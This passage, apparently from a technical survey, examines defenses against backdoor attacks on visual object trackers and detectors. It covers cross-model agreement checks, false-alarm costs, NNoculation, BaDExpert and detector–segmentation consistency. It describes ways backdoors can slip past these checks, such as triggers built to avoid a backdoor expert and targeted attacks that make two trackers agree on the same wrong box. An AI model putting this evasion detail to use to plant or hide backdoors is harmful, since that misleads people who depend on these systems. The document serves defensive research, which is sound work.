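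Gebremedhin and colleagues also tried giving less weight to uncertain memories, both alone and combined with a more robust version of the model. When every frame was perturbed, the combination raised quality from 0.420 to 0.532, recovering about 27 percent of the quality lost to the attack. They don't report testing this against the one-frame attack. A backdoor might be even harder to filter out by uncertainty, because a backdoored model can be confident in its wrong answer.

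### The cost of false alarms

At 30 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of frames produces 1.8 false alarms a minute, or about 2,600 a day for each camera. PercepGuard's original false-alarm rate of 5 percent, if it applied to each separate stretch of ten frames, would produce nine a minute for every tracked object. A check that runs on every frame would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2.6 million to average one false alarm a day per camera.

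The usual remedy is to require several flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.1 percent of frames, three in a row would almost never happen. But a person walking behind a tree or a camera shaking in the wind can disturb many consecutive frames, so the real improvement would be smaller. A defender can measure the improvement by running the check on ordinary video from the same camera.

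Waiting for several flags also weakens the check against the backdoors it should catch most easily, those that move the box to another object. The box jumps in a single frame and then moves normally, so a rule that ignores isolated flags would miss the jump. The defender could instead respond to each jump with a slower test, such as tracking backward to the user's box. At 1.8 false alarms a minute, the slower test would run about once every 33 seconds, which is practical if it takes only a second or two.

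## Cross-model agreement

A tracker that drifts slowly onto a neighboring object can pass every check on its own motion, but its boxes will diverge within a few frames from those of a second tracker that stays on the right object. To compare them, a defender needs only the suspect tracker's boxes and another model to run on the same video. The check doesn't require access to the suspect tracker's weights or a guess about the trigger, but it fails if both models have the same backdoor and make the same mistake.

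### Comparing the boxes

Both trackers start from the user's box and then run separately, each with its own template and search region. The defender computes the IoU between the two trackers' boxes in every frame and raises an alarm if it stays low for too long, such as below 0.5 for ten frames in a row.

For an object of 60 by 40 pixels, a box that is 20 pixels off horizontally has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the correct box. If the suspect tracker drifts by 5 pixels per frame, the overlap falls below the limit in the fifth frame, and the alarm comes in the 14th. The object doesn't completely leave the suspect's search region until about the 26th. At 20 pixels per frame, the alarm comes in the 11th frame, four frames after the suspect has lost the object, but the second tracker is still following it.

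In one of BadTrack's common failures, the tracker follows only the half of the object without the trigger, so its box has an IoU of about 0.5 with a correct one, right at this limit. A limit of 0.6 would catch this failure, but it would also flag more of the ordinary differences in where two trackers draw the edges of a box.

An object detector can replace the second tracker. It needs no starting box and can't drift, though it recognizes only the classes it was trained on. In tracking by detection, the defender can run two detectors and look for boxes that only one returns, which would reveal an object that a trigger has hidden from the other.

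### Settling a disagreement

When two trackers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the overlap between their boxes doesn't show which. A third tracker can break the tie, unless two of the three learned from the same poisoned data and outvote the correct one. The defender can also use a separate network to compare the contents of both boxes with the user's original crop. This is least reliable when the suspect tracker has moved to a look-alike, as it often does under BadTrack. A person could look at the two crops, but only if alarms are rare.

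When two trackers disagree, the simplest rule is to believe the one whose training is more trustworthy. But if the trusted tracker were as good as the suspect one, the defender wouldn't need the suspect one. The rule therefore makes sense only when the trusted tracker is less accurate, and then most disagreements on ordinary video will be the trusted tracker's mistakes. Agreement is more useful to a defender who has two good trackers from unrelated suppliers and fully trusts neither, because an adversary would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in both.

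The second tracker will eventually lose the object too, and the defender will have to restart it. Restarting it from the suspect tracker's current box is a mistake because, if that box is on the wrong object, the second tracker will take its template from that object and the two trackers will then agree. The VOT2018 benchmark restarts lost trackers from the true box, which no deployed system has.

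A safer rule is to keep the user's crop as the template and change only where the tracker searches. A detector can propose candidates across the whole frame, and the second tracker can score each against that crop and resume at the best match. If no candidate scores well, the defender should treat the second tracker as lost and ask the user to mark the object again.

Giving both trackers the user's crop is fairly safe even when it contains FSBA's trigger, as long as the second tracker doesn't have that backdoor. The trigger lowered a benign SiamFC++ tracker's precision by only 3.5 points.

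### Which trackers fail together

The BadTrack experiments give some idea of which pairs would disagree. The table shows the LaSOT AUC that Huang and colleagues measured for three trackers. They did not publish a result for DiMP with altered annotations.

| Tracker | Benign, clean (%) | Benign, triggered (%) | BadTrack with correct annotations, triggered (%) | BadTrack with altered annotations, triggered (%) |
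|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 47.88 | 44.83 | 19.51 | 7.24 |
| OSTrack | 68.11 | 67.48 | 17.49 | 67.78 |
| DiMP | 55.30 | 54.67 | 49.56 | |

A defender might pair SiamRPN++, a Siamese tracker, with OSTrack, which has a very different transformer design. If the poisoned data had altered annotations, only SiamRPN++ would fail, but if the annotations were correct, both trackers would fail on the same videos. OSTrack's attention maps fit this difference, since the trigger draws attention away from the object with correct annotations but not with altered ones.

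These are inferences from trackers that Huang and colleagues ran one at a time, not tests of an agreement defense. The scores still limit how closely two trackers could have agreed. AUC is close to a tracker's average IoU with the true box, and 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the distance between two boxes is at least the difference between their distances from the true box and at most their sum. If two trackers have average IoUs of a and b with the true box, their average IoU with each other must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

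With altered annotations, SiamRPN++ and OSTrack can agree on at most 1 − (0.678 − 0.072), or 0.39, of the triggered video, so they must disagree on much of it. With correct annotations, the limit for the same pair is 0.98, which is too high to show whether they mostly agree or disagree. The limit for OSTrack and DiMP with correct annotations is 0.68.

Two trackers that both fail may still disagree, because their boxes can drift to different places. The defender would then get an alarm but no correct box. The danger is greatest when both trackers are likely to follow the same wrong object, such as the only similar car nearby, because their agreement would then raise no alarm. Researchers could measure how often failed trackers agree by running existing backdoored trackers in pairs and publishing how much their boxes overlap.

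A targeted attack can make different models give the same wrong answer. Gu and colleagues steered SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++ with the same method. At the strongest path setting on GOT10K, the slope for SiamRPN++ rose from 0.051 to 0.276, nearly as high as for SiamFC++. When they enlarged the box and held it in place, the average IoU rose under attack to 0.755 for one tracker and 0.623 for the other. Because it rose, this IoU apparently measures overlap with the box the adversary wanted. If so, the two trackers' boxes would overlap each other by at least 0.38 on average, and possibly by much more. An agreement check might miss many of these frames.

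### Training data and architecture

On triggered videos, OSTrack scores 50 points higher when trained on clean data than when trained on poisoned data with correct annotations. Changing the architecture has a smaller effect on these videos. Huang and colleagues trained DiMP on the same four datasets as OSTrack, and the backdoored DiMP scores 32 points higher than the backdoored OSTrack.

When the attack alters the annotations, the order reverses. Training SiamRPN++ on clean data gains 38 points, while replacing SiamRPN++ with an OSTrack trained on poisoned data gains 61. But a defender doesn't know which version of the attack to expect. Changing the architecture helps against some poisoned data, whereas a tracker trained on clean data from clean starting weights never acquires the backdoor.

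Two well-known trackers may share training data. OSTrack and DiMP both train on COCO, LaSOT, GOT10K and TrackingNet, so a poisoned copy of any one of these datasets could affect both trackers. SiamRPN++ shares only COCO with them. SiamRPN++ and OSTrack both failed because the researchers poisoned the training data of both, and the result would probably be weaker if only COCO contained the trigger.

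*Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi object tracking* describes a similar problem, in which a single poison-only attack degraded both tracking-by-detection systems and models that detect and track in one network. An object with the trigger evades tracking, so two poisoned systems could both miss it and their outputs would still agree.

DiMP looks like a good tracker to pair with a Siamese or transformer tracker, but why it resists the backdoor is unclear. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations: DiMP updates online, and it takes several frames as input without dividing them into template and search region. DiMP did learn something from the poisoned data, because the trigger lowers the backdoored version's score by 4.8 points and a benign version's by only 0.6. Running the backdoored DiMP with updating switched off would help to separate the two explanations. A sharp fall in its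 score on triggered videos would mean that updating protects it, while little change would mean that the backdoor was weak from the start.

TSBA makes DiMP's resistance a poor basis for a general rule. Zhang and colleagues claim that TSBA also significantly degrades trackers that use temporal information. The attack places triggers on the object and in a selected part of the background, so it may depend less on the division that DiMP lacks. But a tracker can use temporal information without updating itself online, so the claim doesn't necessarily extend to DiMP.

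### Model pairs tested on classifiers

Researchers have tested agreement defenses against backdoors in classifiers, often using an altered copy of the suspect model as the second model. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020) retrains the suspect on clean images and noisy versions of them, using the highest learning rate that keeps clean accuracy within a chosen margin, such as 3 points. The original and the retrained copy then run side by side. When their labels differ, the system quarantines the image and returns the copy's label.

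The pair always outputs the copy's label and uses the original only to flag images on which the two disagree. Retraining alone lowered the attack success rate from above 90 percent to between 0 and about 43 percent. Once 200 images have been quarantined, *NNoculation* trains another network to imitate the trigger, adds the imitation triggers to correctly labeled clean images, and retrains both models on them. This lowered the attack success rate to below 4 percent but reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 3.5 points.

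The second model therefore only has to respond to the trigger differently from the original often enough to fill the quarantine, even if it isn't fully repaired. Fine-tuning undid nearly half of BadTrack's damage to SiamRPN++, which is too little to make the tracker usable but might be enough to make it and its fine-tuned copy disagree. The high learning rate is also worth trying on FSBA, since the experiment on that backdoor used a low one.

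Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, make two altered copies of the suspect classifier. They fine-tune one on correctly labeled clean images, which weakens the backdoor. They fine-tune the other gently on deliberately mislabeled clean images. It forgets its ordinary task but keeps the backdoor, so they call it the backdoor expert. If the suspect gives an image the label y, the defender computes

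score = (fine-tuned copy's confidence in y) ÷ (backdoor expert's confidence in y)

and rejects the image if the score is low. Suppose the suspect labels an image "dog". If the fine-tuned copy has a confidence of 0.9 in "dog" and the expert 0.1, the score is 9, and the image is probably clean. If the confidences are 0.2 and 0.95, the score is 0.21, and the label probably comes from a trigger.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, AUROC averaged 99.0 percent. The average attack success rate fell from 97.2 to 5.1 percent, and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The fine-tuned copy alone had an AUROC above 95 percent with more than 1,000 clean images, but below 90 percent with fewer. When Xie and colleagues designed a trigger to avoid activating the expert, AUROC fell to 87.0 percent, although that attack succeeded only 73.5 percent of the time even without a defense.

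The expert would be hard to adapt to an untargeted tracker backdoor. A classifier's expert is recognizable because it still returns the adversary's label after unlearning everything else. A tracker that has unlearned how to track loses the object with or without the trigger, so its failure doesn't reveal a backdoor. The method might suit TAT, because an expert that still jumps to the trigger would be easy to recognize.

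An altered copy of the suspect model starts with the same backdoor and may keep part of it. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) instead compares the suspect's mapping from features to labels with that of a separate classifier trained on the defender's own validation data. However, the defender may have too little data to train that classifier well. Veldanda and colleagues had only nine validation images per person for one face dataset, and estimated that a network trained from scratch on those alone would be 17 percent less accurate.

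### A detector paired with a segmentation model

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to what a video pipeline needs. They run an object detector and a segmentation model on the same street scene. An object counts as a match if both models find it with the same label and with an IoU above a limit such as 0.5. The consistency score is

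C = 2·C_det·C_seg ÷ (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation model.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images, with faint adversarial perturbations aimed at one model in each pair. Every pair had an AUROC above 85 percent for distinguishing perturbed images from clean ones, and most were above 95 percent. These attacks disturb detections across the whole image, which makes them easier to notice than most backdoors. If a scene contains ten pedestrians and a trigger hides one from the detector, C_det is still 1 and C_seg is 0.9, so C is 0.95. Chen and colleagues warn that even a threshold of 0.75 causes false alarms, so a defender relying on this score would miss the hidden pedestrian. To catch such a backdoor, the defender would have to examine unmatched objects one by one, preferably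 over several frames.

The perturbations carried over mainly between models with similar backbones. One made for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The mAP of a segmentation model with a transformer backbone fell only from 21.0 to 9.4. Comparing models with similar backbones still detected the attack well, because both models failed but returned different objects. This suggests that two trackers with an untargeted backdoor could both fail and still trigger an alarm. The result doesn't extend to a backdoor that steers both trackers to the same box.

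Some defenses look for disagreement within a single detector, so they don't need a second one. *ODPure* (2026) corrupts the input in several ways and compares the detector's results. It relies on the observation that real objects degrade about equally under different corruptions, while triggers are unusually sensitive to particular ones. Zhang and Liang's MIA method compares two modules of a detector and also uses their disagreement to choose which one to reset before fine-tuning. Zhang and Liang report a backdoor removal rate about 90 percent better than fine-tuning alone, with a loss of less than 4 percent on clean data. A customer who receives only the final boxes can't compare or reset modules, but can still run a second detector.

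A defender could also check the camera's detector against a second sensor, such as a laser scanner. A printed trigger changes what the camera records but hardly changes the shape that the scanner measures, so the scanner could confirm that a pedestrian is present when the detector returns nothing. It would help less when a tracker switches between two cars of the same size, because both cars are present. The defender would also have to match each laser measurement to the right box, and an attacker can inject false objects into the scan. Estimating depth from the camera image is a weaker substitute, since a trigger in the image could affect the depth model too. Chen and colleagues say that an earlier method, which compared edges from segmentation with edges from estimated depth, detected only perturbations that covered the entire image.

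### False alarms on ordinary video

Even benign trackers disagree considerably. On clean LaSOT videos, SiamRPN++ and OSTrack score 47.88 and 68.11 percent, so their boxes overlap by at most 0.80 on average and possibly by as little as 0.16. On the shorter GOT10K videos, their average overlaps with the true box are 68.30 and 85.27 percent. If both were tested on the same videos, their average overlap with each other is at least 0.54. Longer videos give each tracker more time to lose the target independently of the other.

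Suppose two models disagree on 5 percent of clean clips and 90 percent of triggered ones, and one clip in 10,000 is triggered. On average, 10,000 clips will produce about 500 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about 0.18 percent of alarms are real. If each clip lasts ten seconds, that is about 18 false alarms per hour of video. For half of the alarms to be real, the models could disagree on only about one clean clip in 11,000.

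The main *NNoculation* results assume that 20 percent of inputs carry the trigger. With the same invented disagreement rates, 82 percent of alarms would then be real. Veldanda and colleagues found that the defense still worked when only slightly more than 4 percent of inputs were triggered. If only one clip in 10,000 carried the trigger, however, the first 200 quarantined clips would contain an average of 0.36 triggered ones, so there would usually be no examples from which to learn the trigger.

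The choice of partner model affects the number of false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that models with similar designs and backbones agreed more on clean images. The best partner for a suspect OSTrack may therefore be another OSTrack with clean training data and a clean backbone. On triggered videos, a benign OSTrack and one backdoored with the correct-annotation version of BadTrack can overlap by at most 0.50 on average. Pairing different designs protects against some shared poison but causes more false alarms.

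### Computing cost and shared backbones

A second tracker of the same size roughly doubles the computation. *BaDExpert* runs three networks per image, far fewer than the 81 detector runs that TRACE needs. The defender can reduce the added computation by running the second tracker only on every fifth frame. A car that is 60 pixels wide and moves 7 pixels per frame then moves 35 pixels between checks and stays entirely inside the search region. If the second tracker runs on every tenth frame, the car moves 70 pixels between checks, the most the region allows, and a turn or a camera shake could make the tracker lose it.

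A driving system may already run a detector and a segmentation model, so comparing their outputs adds little computation. Many such systems use one backbone for both tasks to save computation, but Chen and colleagues suggest that separate backbones may be more secure.

Trackers from unrelated suppliers can share a backbone, because developers often start from the same pretrained weights. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a network for US street signs and then retrained it for another task. The backdoor survived, and the trigger lowered accuracy on the new task by 25 percent on average. Two trackers built on such a backbone could have the same backdoor even if every tracking video used to train them was clean.

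BadTrack's backdoor may lie partly in the backbone too. Huang and colleagues plotted the backbone features of 100 frames from ten videos for each version of the attack on SiamRPN++, and the triggered frames were clearly separate from the clean ones in both plots. They didn't show the same plot for a benign tracker, whose features might also shift a little when a chessboard appears on the object. Still, building a second tracker on the suspect tracker's backbone would be risky, even if the defender trained new branches on clean videos.
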